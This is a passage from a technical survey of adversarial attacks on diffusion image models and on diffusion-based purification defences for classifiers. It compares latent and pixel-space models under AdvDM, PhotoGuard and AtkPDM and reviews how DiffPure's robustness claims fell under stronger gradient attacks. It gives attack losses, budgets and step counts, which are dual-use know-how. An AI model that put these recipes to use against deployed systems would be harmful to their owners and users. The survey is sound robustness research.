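Chen and colleagues suspected that their attack works mainly on the image encoder. They compared 1,000 clean and attacked images and found that the attack shifted the encoder's output much more than random noise did. The shift also differed between the can policy, where the attack succeeded, and the lifting policy, which resisted it. But the denoiser receives the image only through the encoder, so any perturbation that changes the robot's movements must first change the encoder's output. The attack could succeed because the encoder amplifies small changes in the image, or because the denoiser is too sensitive to modest changes in the encoder's output. Separating these explanations would require replacing one part at a time.

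The evidence from autoencoders is also mixed, since attacking the latent code worked clearly better on house numbers but slightly worse on faces. Flows keep every dimension of the image and their scores still collapse under attack, so compression isn't necessary for adversarial weakness. A compressing encoder may be a convenient place to attack without being the root cause.

Failure is also measured differently for each type of model. An autoencoder's reconstruction can move towards the attacker's target by degrees, and a normalizing flow's likelihood is right or wrong only relative to a chosen threshold. Robot tasks have a clear pass or fail, as classification does, but many different movements can lift the same block, so a perturbation can change the policy's output substantially without causing a failure. Hijacking a robot requires making it perform the movement the attacker chose, so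 causing the task to fail isn't enough.

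## Perturbing the input image: latent against pixel-space diffusion

Image editing is a better test of whether the encoder is the weak part, because latent diffusion models have an image encoder and pixel-space models don't. If the same attack ruins the edits of latent models but not those of pixel-space models, the encoder is the likely cause.

### Maximising the denoising error

*Adversarial Example Does Good* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard attack, AdvDM. Like the attack on normalizing flows, it aims to change the picture slightly so that the model assigns it a low probability. A diffusion model can't compute that probability in practice, so AdvDM instead maximises the training loss, which comes from an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the negative log-likelihood itself rises, so only experiments can show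 whether the attack works.

For a latent diffusion model with image encoder $\mathcal E$, the attacker looks for a picture $x$ within the perturbation budget that maximises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}(x)=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big\|\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathcal E(x)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)-\epsilon\Big\|^2$$

Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, give the version for pixel-space models, which simply drops the encoder:

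$$\mathcal L_{\text{pixel}}(x)=\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big\|\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)-\epsilon\Big\|^2$$

PGD then runs almost as it does on a classifier, here with steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255. At each step the attacker draws a random time step $t$ and fresh noise $\epsilon$, measures how badly the denoiser predicts that noise, and backpropagates the error once to the pixels. Because each step uses new noise, the perturbation learns to work on average across draws, not just for one. The attacker never has to backpropagate through the whole denoising chain, the same shortcut that worked against robot policies.

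Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM mainly on textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the text encoder from about five pictures so that a user can ask for more pictures of the same thing. They applied AdvDM to 100 photographs of aeroplanes, learned words from them and generated 1,000 new pictures. Precision in the table is the share of generated pictures that resemble the reference pictures.

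| Largest change per value | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.3 | 0.001 |

The perturbation budget that is enough to fool classifiers is thus also enough to severely degrade textual inversion on a latent diffusion model. At 2/255, precision fell by more than half while FID hardly moved, so whether an attack appears to have worked can depend on the measure used. The evaluation compares the generated pictures with the attacked ones, not the clean originals, so some of the rise in FID at the largest budgets may come from visible noise in the reference set.

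Results at the default 40 steps also understate how strong the attack can be. At 8/255, the FID was 123 after 10 steps, 186 after 40 and 212 after 1,000, though 1,000 steps took 167 seconds per picture, compared with 6 seconds for 40 steps.

The denoising error is a less direct measure of failure than a classifier's loss. Xue and Chen report results for AdvDM, which raises the denoising error, and for a reversed version that lowers it. On their test pictures at a budget of 16/255, AdvDM raised the FID of edits from 166 to 297, and the reversed version raised it to 221. Making a picture easier to denoise therefore also made the edits worse, though by less. By contrast, reversing a classifier attack would normally make the classifier more confident in the correct label.

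### Which part of Stable Diffusion is most vulnerable

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models*, attacked each part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately, searching for the perturbation that moved that part's output furthest from its output on the clean image. They used 100 photographs with five editing prompts each, and a perturbation budget of 0.1. This budget is larger than the usual 8/255 whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 (about 26/255) or from −1 to 1 (about 13/255).

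The table shows the main results. The CLIP score measures how well each edit matches the prompt, and SSIM measures how similar it is to the edit of the clean picture. ResNet blocks are the convolutional layers of the denoiser, which also has self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward layers.

| Part attacked | CLIP score | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.74 | 1.000 | 167.9 |
| none, random noise added | 34.18 | 0.198 | 179.0 |
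| image encoder | 33.82 | 0.226 | 172.5 |
| ResNet blocks | 29.89 | 0.076 | 206.3 |
| self-attention | 32.37 | 0.108 | 206.2 |
| cross-attention | 34.48 | 0.250 | 171.3 |
| feed-forward layers | 31.72 | 0.096 | 190.1 |
| image decoder | 34.14 | 0.223 | 184.0 |

Attacking the ResNet blocks did the most damage. Attacking the encoder did little more damage than random noise, and slightly less by SSIM and FID. Cross-attention, where the prompt enters the model, was the least useful target for an attacker who can change only the image. The ranking was less clear for inpainting, in which the model redraws only part of an image. There, the encoder attack lowered the CLIP score from 34.40 to 33.04, slightly more than the ResNet attack, which lowered it to 33.44.

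These results rank components by how effective they are as attack targets, which isn't quite the same as ranking them by how vulnerable each is on its own. A perturbation aimed at the ResNet blocks must first pass through the encoder, which may amplify it.

The perturbations were also fragile. Randomly resizing and padding the attacked image before editing raised the CLIP score under the ResNet attack from 29.89 to 33.84, while JPEG compression raised it only to 30.75.

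### Transfer between versions of Stable Diffusion

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then used perturbations made on one model to attack another. The CLIP scores below are for attacks on the denoiser's ResNet blocks.

| Perturbation made on | Tested on version 1.4 | Tested on version 1.5 | Tested on version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 34.54 | 34.74 | 32.03 |
| version 1.4 | 30.93 | 31.40 | 29.13 |
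| version 1.5 | 29.73 | 29.89 | 28.48 |
| version 2.1 | 33.85 | 33.94 | 27.98 |

Perturbations from version 1.5 worked nearly as well on version 2.1 as version 2.1's own. Perturbations from version 2.1 mostly failed on version 1.5, lowering its score by only 0.80, compared with 4.85 for version 1.5's own perturbations and 0.56 for random noise.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that version 2 inherited the defects of version 1 and added new ones, which makes it more vulnerable. Their results only partly support this. Version 2.1 lost 4.05 points to an attack on its own ResNet blocks, less than version 1.5 lost, although attacks on its encoder and decoding layers hurt it more. Perturbations made using version 1.5 also worked better on version 1.4 than those made using version 1.4 itself. This suggests, as with the masked classifier defences, that the attack on version 1.4, which had only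 15 steps, was far from the strongest possible. The asymmetry could therefore partly reflect how well the search for perturbations happened to go on each model.

Attacks on the encoder show no such asymmetry. Version 1.5 scored between 33.82 and 33.84, and version 2.1 between 30.60 and 30.65, whichever of the three versions the perturbation came from. Scores this close would be expected if the versions use almost the same encoder, in which case an encoder attack hardly needs to transfer. Attacks transferred less well to InstructPix2Pix, an instruction-following editing model with a different architecture. The ResNet attack from version 1.5 lowered its score from 34.45 to 33.30, while an attack computed on InstructPix2Pix itself lowered it to 31.65.

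The attacker doesn't need to know the user's prompt either. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues made a perturbation with one prompt and edited the picture with another, the ResNet attack was at least as effective as before, with a CLIP score of 28.27. But the prompts for each picture described similar scenes, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work with a completely different prompt.

### Latent and pixel-space models under the same attack

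All of these experiments used latent models. Xue and Chen ran the denoising-error attack on three latent and three pixel-space models. The latent models were Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT-XL/2, whose denoiser is a transformer. The pixel-space models were Guided Diffusion, an OpenAI model trained on ImageNet, and the first two stages of DeepFloyd IF, an open text-to-image model. Stage I generates a 64×64-pixel image, and stage II enlarges it to 256×256.

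They attacked each picture with full access to the model, edited it with SDEdit, and compared the edits with a reference set. The pictures were a subset of ImageNet's validation photographs for the ImageNet models, and 400 cartoons, artworks, landscapes and portraits for the others. The table gives the FID of the edits.

| Model | Diffusion runs on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
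| DiT-XL/2 | latent code | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | latent code | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | latent code | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| Guided Diffusion | pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

At 8/255, the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 quadrupled, while that of DeepFloyd IF's second stage went from 85 to 82, a slight improvement probably due to chance. Other measures show the same pattern. At the same budget, LPIPS, the distance between the edit and the original picture, rose from 0.22 to 0.60 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only from 0.21 to 0.22 for Guided Diffusion. The pixel-space models showed small effects at 16/255. SSIM fell from 0.66 to 0.57 for Guided Diffusion and from 0.84 to 0.76 for DeepFloyd IF's second stage, perhaps because some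 of the perturbation survived into the edited picture.

Some rows are more informative than others. Stage I has an FID of 186 before any attack, about the same as Stable Diffusion after an attack at 8/255, so FID is a poor measure of the attack's effect on Stage I. Stage II receives a 64×64 version of the picture alongside the one it edits, and Xue and Chen held that small version fixed while they attacked the large one. At least during the attack, the denoiser therefore had unperturbed information about the picture's content. Guided Diffusion has neither problem and was just as stable, so it is the best evidence of the three.

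Xue and Chen also tried two stronger attacks. The first, an end-to-end attack from the image-protection tool PhotoGuard, backpropagates through the entire editing process to spoil the final picture. The second, from *Targeted Attack Improves Protection Against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (Zheng, Liang and Wu, 2023), pulls the denoiser's prediction towards a fixed target instead of just making it worse. Both attacks work on latent models but failed on pixel-space ones, though Xue and Chen show this with example pictures and give no scores. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, a later version of the same work, reports that attacks adapted to pixel-space models also failed.

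An end-to-end attack sounds like the hardest test, but the long denoising chain can defeat it, as it did on one robot policy.

### Does the encoder explain the difference?

Xue and Chen attribute latent diffusion models' vulnerability to the encoder. The perturbation budget limits the change to the pixels but not the resulting change to the latent code. They cite *Towards Effective Protection Against Diffusion-Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, in which Xue, Liang and colleagues measured changes to the latent code up to ten times as large as the changes to the image. In a pixel-space model, the perturbation goes straight to the denoiser, which has learned to handle Gaussian noise of every strength.

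For example, when picture and noise have equal weight, a change of 8/255 (0.063 on the model's scale) reaches a pixel-space denoiser as 0.044, against noise of 0.71. If an encoder first enlarged the change tenfold, a latent denoiser would receive 0.44, more than half the size of the noise. Real latent codes won't follow this exactly, because ten is the top of the reported range and the enlargement varies with the picture and the attack.

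That calculation treats each value separately, but small changes chosen to push the output the same way add up. In a linear score over the 196,608 values of a 256×256 picture, the perturbation of 0.044 would still outweigh the noise by about 28 to 1. Over the 16,384 values of Stable Diffusion's latent code, the enlarged perturbation would outweigh it by about 80 to 1. By this estimate the encoder strengthens the attack, and it would do so much more if "ten times" refers to the length of the whole change rather than to each value. But the pixel-space model should fail too, so if pixel-space models really are robust, their denoisers can't behave like a linear score.

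Training on Gaussian noise doesn't guarantee that either. The proof in the earlier randomized smoothing example covered changes with a total length of about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise, while the perturbation here is about 28 standard deviations long.

Better evidence for the encoder comes from a shortcut that Xue, Liang and colleagues use in their method, Diff-Protect. The full gradient of the denoising error multiplies three things: the error itself, the derivative of the denoiser, and the derivative of the encoder. Their method leaves out the derivative of the denoiser:

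$$\nabla_x \mathcal L \approx \mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x}\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noised code and $\lambda(t)$ is a weight. The attacker still uses the denoiser's error but backpropagates only through the encoder. In Xue and Chen's test at 16/255, FID rose from 166 for clean images to 299 with this version and 297 with the full gradient. Ignoring the denoiser's derivative didn't weaken the attack in this test, so the attack probably doesn't depend on a weakness specific to the denoiser.

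PhotoGuard's simpler attack supports the same conclusion. It pushes the picture's latent code towards that of a target picture, much like the latent attack on autoencoders, and it never runs the denoiser. In the same test, it raised FID to 375, more than either version of the denoising-error attack did.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Zhang, Xu and colleagues that attacking the encoder is barely more effective than adding random noise. Two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. PhotoGuard pushes the latent code toward a particular target, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues only pushed it away from its original value. They also edited at a strength of 0.7, which adds a lot of noise before denoising, while Xue and Chen's comparison used 0.3. More noise hides more of the picture and presumably more of the attack's change to the latent code. Running both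 attacks at both strengths would settle much of the disagreement. A more direct test of the encoder's role would bypass the encoder and change the latent code itself by only 0.063 per value, to see whether Stable Diffusion's denoiser then resists the attack as well as a pixel-space denoiser does.

### A stronger attack on pixel-space models

The failures Xue and Chen report may be due more to the attacks than to the models, since they mostly took losses designed for latent models and removed the encoder. *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) introduces AtkPDM, an attack designed for pixel-space models from the start.

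AtkPDM targets the middle layers of the denoising U-Net, where the image is compressed into a small set of features, rather than the U-Net's final prediction. The attack adds noise of the same strength to the clean and altered images, runs each through the denoiser once, and tries to increase the distance between their middle-layer features. It uses the same distance measure as FID, but applies it to two images instead of two large sets of images.

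The attack measures the change to the picture with a similar distance between features of a separately trained classifier, and doesn't cap the change to individual pixels. Whenever the distance exceeds a limit, the attacker adjusts the picture until the distance is back within the limit. A second version, AtkPDM+, searches over the latent code of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decodes the result. The autoencoder only keeps the altered picture looking natural and isn't part of the model under attack.

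Shih and colleagues attacked three small pixel-space models that generate churches, cats and faces, using 30 pictures for each model, and then attacked DeepFloyd IF. They edited each clean picture and its altered version with the same random seed. Each cell in the table gives two LPIPS distances, first between the clean and altered pictures and then between their edits. An attacker wants the first distance to be small and the second to be large.

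| Model | AdvDM | Diff-Protect | AtkPDM | AtkPDM+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 0.73 → 0.17 | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.13 → 0.33 |
| Cats | 0.65 → 0.10 | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.29 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.18 |
| Faces | 0.64 → 0.02 | 0.91 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.12 → 0.24 |
| DeepFloyd IF | not reported | 0.46 → 0.36 | not reported | 0.06 → 0.10 |

The older attacks made obvious changes to the input, but editing removed most of them. On faces, AdvDM's noise almost disappeared from the edited image. On the three small models, AtkPDM+ changed the input much less, and editing at least doubled the size of those changes.

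The budget isn't comparable with 8/255, though. Changing every value in a picture by the full 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, the lowest possible within that cap. The pictures altered by AtkPDM and AtkPDM+ average between 28.0 and 29.4 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of roughly 9/255 to 10/255. Some values must therefore have changed by more than Xue and Chen's 8/255 cap allows, although their 16/255 budget would allow a change of this average size. This estimate is rough, because the reported PSNRs barely differ between attacks whose other scores are far apart.

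A larger budget doesn't explain the whole gain. In an experiment on the church model, Shih and colleagues combined the old denoising-error loss with their own limit on visible change. This changed the input by 0.13, the same amount as AtkPDM+, but changed the edit by only 0.08, compared with 0.33 for AtkPDM+. Most of that difference seems to come from the choice of loss, so Xue and Chen's results partly reflect a loss poorly suited to pixel-space models. On their project page for *Pixel Is Not A Barrier*, Shih and colleagues conclude that pixel-space models withstand changes at the level of pixels but not of perception.

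DeepFloyd IF was more resistant. The edit changed by only 0.10 under AtkPDM+, and CLIP's image features for the clean and attacked edits had a cosine similarity of 0.86. Diff-Protect changed the edits more, but only by visibly damaging the input. DeepFloyd IF is the largest and most capable of the four models and the closest to a commercial product, so the strongest published results against pixel-space diffusion come from the models that matter least in practice. These results also measure how much an edit changed, not whether it became useless. The two experiments' SSIM scores can't be compared because Xue and Chen measured against the original picture.

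AtkPDM+ transferred between two of the small models. Perturbations made on the church model changed a bedroom model's edits by 0.29, compared with 0.33 on the church model. Shih and colleagues give no figure for a random change of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.29 is due to the attack. Cropping and resizing made this attack slightly stronger, although a similar step nearly undid the attack on Stable Diffusion. Neither JPEG compression nor purification with Stable Diffusion weakened it, as measured by LPIPS. Shih and colleagues didn't try purification with a pixel-space model, a method that can clean many protected images.

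### GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and newer latent models

None of these experiments attacked GLIDE, DALL-E 2 or Imagen. DeepFloyd IF is the closest stand-in for Imagen, since both generate images at 64×64 and upscale them in stages. Guided Diffusion is a less close match for GLIDE because it takes no text prompt. Judging by these stand-ins, a perturbation of 8/255 made with the denoising-error attack would probably have little effect on edits made with GLIDE or Imagen. A feature-based attack might have more, but the result on DeepFloyd IF suggests the effect would be modest.

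DALL-E 2 is a harder case because its decoder generates images from a CLIP image vector. If that vector comes from a user's picture, an attacker can target CLIP's image encoder and does not need to disturb the pixel denoiser. A model that runs diffusion in pixel space can therefore still have an encoder that processes the input image.

The encoder explanation can be tested on latent models released in 2025 and 2026. If it is right, a new denoiser should not help much when the encoder still enlarges small changes, and the result on DiT-XL/2 shows that replacing the U-Net with a transformer doesn't remove the weakness. A sturdier encoder should help, which is the assumption behind the work on adversarially training Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The rise in FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 can't be used to predict the rise on a model with a different encoder, and the uneven transfer between versions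 1.5 and 2.1 is another reason to test each model separately.

How well a perturbation works also depends on the editing method. SDEdit adds random noise to the picture, while inversion-based editors run the sampler backwards to find the particular noise from which the model would redraw it. Hong (2025), in *DIA The Adversarial Exposure of Deterministic Inversion in Diffusion Models*, notes that AdvDM and PhotoGuard are considerably less effective against inversion-based editors, even on latent models.

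## Diffusion models as a defence for classifiers, and how their strength was measured

If small perturbations have little effect on a pixel-space diffusion model, the model might also protect other networks from them. A defender could use it to denoise every suspect picture before classifying it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed this defence, called DiffPure, and reported a robust accuracy above 70% on CIFAR-10 without retraining the classifier. Later tests measured about 46%, and about 24% when the attacker knows the random noise in advance. The defence stayed the same, so the drop comes from better attacks.

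### Noise, denoise, classify

DiffPure handles a suspect picture in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen step $t^*$.
2. Denoise from $t^*$ back to zero, with fresh noise at each step.
3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

The first two steps are SDEdit without a new prompt, and the same procedure can strip protective perturbations from artworks. On CIFAR-10, $t^*$ is about 100 steps out of 1,000, where $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ is roughly 0.90. Noising to that point multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 in the original image becomes about 0.06, roughly a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

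More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that, as noise grows, the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked pictures never increases. They also bound the distance between the purified picture $\hat x$ and the clean original $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat x - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

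Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ don't depend on it. The last two terms represent the loss of content, and they are zero without noise and grow as it increases. The first term stays the same however much noise the defender adds, so the bound can't show that purification removes the perturbation. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result on distributions doesn't guarantee that an individual purified picture still belongs to its original class, so a heavily noised cat may come back as a convincing dog.

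In one of the original tests, raising $t^*$ from 75 to 100 steps lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02% and raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40%. The best noise level depends on the task. Nie and colleagues used up to half of the full noising process for detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces. At that point the original picture has a weight of only about 0.28 in the noisy image, yet clean accuracy was still 93.77%.

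DiffPure was attractive mainly because it isn't designed for one kind of attack. With a smaller classifier, it scored 70.0% against changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, 70.9% against changes with an $L_2$ length of 1, and 55.0% against an attack that shifts pixels sideways. A network adversarially trained against the first kind scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%, respectively. But the reliability of DiffPure's figures depends on how accurate the gradients used in the attacks were.

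### Getting a gradient through the purifier

As with image generation, a white-box attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the network's internal values for each step, so a hundred steps take about a hundred times the memory of one. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally but, when computing the gradient, pretends that it returned its input unchanged. This is cheap and often inaccurate.
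- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, treats denoising as a continuous equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient. Memory stays constant. In theory the gradient is exact, but in practice it inherits the errors of the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process, proposed by Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter chain and uses the perturbation on the full one.
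- Checkpointing keeps only the intermediate pictures. The attacker recomputes one step at a time, starting from the last, and discards its internal values before moving on to the next. This gives the full gradient at the price of extra computation.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, used the last approach on chains of up to 1,000 steps with almost constant memory. Even a correctly computed gradient can fade over such a long chain, so they added a second term to the attacker's loss:

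$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathbb E_t\big[\alpha(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $x_t$ is the image at step $t$ while noise is being added, $x'_t$ is the image at the same step while noise is being removed, $d$ is a distance, and $\alpha(t)$ is a weight. Pushing $x_t$ and $x'_t$ apart gives the attacker a useful signal at many steps, not only the last.

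Randomness is a separate problem. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so a gradient from one run describes only that run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $K$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[L(g(f_\xi(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(g(f_{\xi_k}(x)), y)$$

Here $f_\xi$ is the purifier with random draws $\xi$, and $g$ is the classifier. $K$ is usually 20. With 200 PGD steps and 100 denoising steps per run, attacking one small photograph takes 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 passes through the denoiser, each with a backward pass. *Keep It Real* (2025), a paper mainly about other purifiers, reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier occupied two A100 processors for two days. An earlier attempt that needed less compute, using approximate gradients, had left accuracy at 69%. Because these attacks need so much compute, researchers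 usually test a few hundred pictures instead of the full test set of 10,000.

### The claimed accuracy falls

When Lee and Kim changed only the method for computing the gradient, DiffPure's score under PGD with EOT fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84% with the surrogate process. They also found that AutoAttack, the standard choice for adversarially trained networks, works less well here. DiffPure scored 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points above the lower PGD result.

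Other defences fell further. GDMP, a purifier that steers denoising towards the input picture, dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Stable Neural ODE, whose gradient masking a transfer attack exposed on RobustBench, scored 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with full gradients. The underlying classifier scored 53.69% on its own, so adding the defence lowered the score by 4.41 points.

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) then combined checkpointed full gradients with 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step. The table lists the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including two from *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025).

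| Test | Attack | Pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with EOT, adjoint gradients | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 512 in their other tests | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | DiffAttack, full gradients | probably 128 | 46.88% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 512 | 45.83% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD with EOT, new noise at test time | – | 59.3% |
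| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD, same noise in attack and test | – | 23.7% |

The figure of 128 is an inference from the robust accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for their attack, which are all multiples of 1/128. With 128 pictures, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, compared with 2.2 for 512, so the three results near 46% agree as closely as expected. The choice of classifier doesn't explain the drop, because DiffAttack also lowered the robust accuracy for a larger classifier to 45.31%, from the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had claimed.

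DiffPure has a robust accuracy of 46%, which is about the same as the 2018 network of Madry and colleagues and nearly 28 points below the record for adversarial training. In 2022, DiffPure had appeared to beat comparable adversarially trained networks by about five points.

Li and colleagues checked whether more effort would lower the figure again. It was 45.64% with 40 runs per step and 46.16% with 400 steps, so their attack had levelled off. The last row of the table shows why it was too early to conclude that the estimate was close to the true worst case, although levelling off normally suggests this.

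### How much of the protection is randomness?

Once a tester fixes the random draws $\xi$, the purifier becomes deterministic, and PGD can attack the exact function that will process the image. Yuezhang and Wei measured 23.7% accuracy this way, compared with 71.9% when plain PGD faced new noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under BPDA from 63.7% to 29.5%. A concurrent study by Liu and colleagues found 16.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a similar method. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists another result from that study, 4.98% for DDIM, a sampler that adds no noise while denoising.

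Averaging over many runs doesn't close this gap. The attacker optimises against the average purifier, but the defence uses a single random draw, so this is in effect a transfer attack between two versions of the same defence. These versions differ so much that perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging raised the correlation with the best attack for the actual draw to only 0.17.

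Yuezhang and Wei conclude that most of the reported robustness comes from randomness, but the share depends on the attack used for comparison. The gap is 48 points with plain PGD and 36 with their own averaged attack. It falls to about 22 points, or half of the total, when calculated from the 45.83% that Li and colleagues found with a stronger averaged attack, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

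The value of that half depends on the attacker. Outsiders normally can't know which noise the defender will draw, so 23.7% is too pessimistic for an attacker with a single attempt, unless the system reuses a seed. But an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly needs the defence to fail only once. If the defence classifies an attacked picture correctly in 80% of runs, it gets all ten of ten independent runs right only 11% of the time. The defender can purify the picture many times and take a majority vote, but an attack averaged over many noise draws is then optimised against nearly the same system it faces.

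The protection that remains with fixed noise is real. Yuezhang and Wei found that denoising moves an attacked picture further from the original, not back towards it as was usually assumed. The average $L_2$ distance from the clean picture rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. The purifier redraws details, and its random draws affect the output about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do.

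With the noise fixed, however, slightly different versions of a picture end up close together. A cloud of such versions with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24, around a centre that isn't the original picture. Yuezhang and Wei measure this with the compression rate,

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-f_\xi(x_0)\|}{\|\eta\|}$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\eta$ a small change to it. A smaller value means stronger compression, which leaves a perturbation less room to push the picture across the classifier's decision boundary. The table gives the average rate and the fixed-noise accuracy for the standard random sampler and for DDIM.

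| Noising steps | Random sampler: rate | Accuracy | DDIM: rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

Results from different samplers fall on roughly the same curve, so the amount of compression predicts the protection better than the type of sampler does. But the compression rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker looks for the directions that the purifier compresses least. According to Yuezhang and Wei's analysis, these directions lead from one plausible picture to another, and the purifier largely preserves changes along them.

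### Newer purifiers, tested unevenly

Researchers have kept proposing better purifiers. ADBM, by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the diffusion model on attacked images so that it learns to return clean ones. It outperformed DiffPure by an average of 4.4 points on CIFAR-10 under the strong attack Li and colleagues used.

Other results are hard to compare because the tests differ so much. *MANI-Pure* (2025) used ten attack steps and averaged ten runs. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) used 200 steps on CIFAR-10, but with gradients from a surrogate process. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) used 200 steps and 20 runs, and reports 55.90% on photographed house numbers, compared with 47.90% for ADBM.

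Nguyen and colleagues add more noise than DiffPure, then guide the image back to a ring-shaped region around the input, near enough to keep its content but far enough away that the perturbation doesn't return. Their purifier needs fewer than 38 steps, which makes it practical to compute full gradients, and it takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure. Their main result, 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, was measured with AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against purifiers. They also took the figures for rival purifiers from earlier papers instead of attacking them again.

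*PurSAMERE* reports 69.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a deterministic attack, much more than DiffPure achieves with fixed noise. That attack relies on BPDA, which overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points in Lee and Kim's comparison. The 69.08% figure needs to be confirmed with an attack that uses full gradients.

### A guarantee from an off-the-shelf denoiser

Weak attacks can't inflate the results of randomized smoothing, but the classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier to remove the noise.

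Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a picture, while a diffusion model expects a picture that has also shrunk slightly. The two match at the step where

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

For example, noise of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1, which corresponds to $\bar\alpha_t = 0.8$. The defender adds the noise, multiplies the picture by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, runs the denoiser once and classifies the resulting estimate of the clean picture. The defender repeats this with new noise, counts the votes for each class and calculates the guaranteed radius from the counts.

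A single denoising pass gave better accuracy than the full chain. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first pass already has all the available information about the picture, and that further random steps can only destroy some of it. A full chain produces sharper details, but these are made up and may belong to the wrong class. A single pass also takes much less computation, which is important because they used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 picture. That takes about two minutes at their speed of 825 copies per second.

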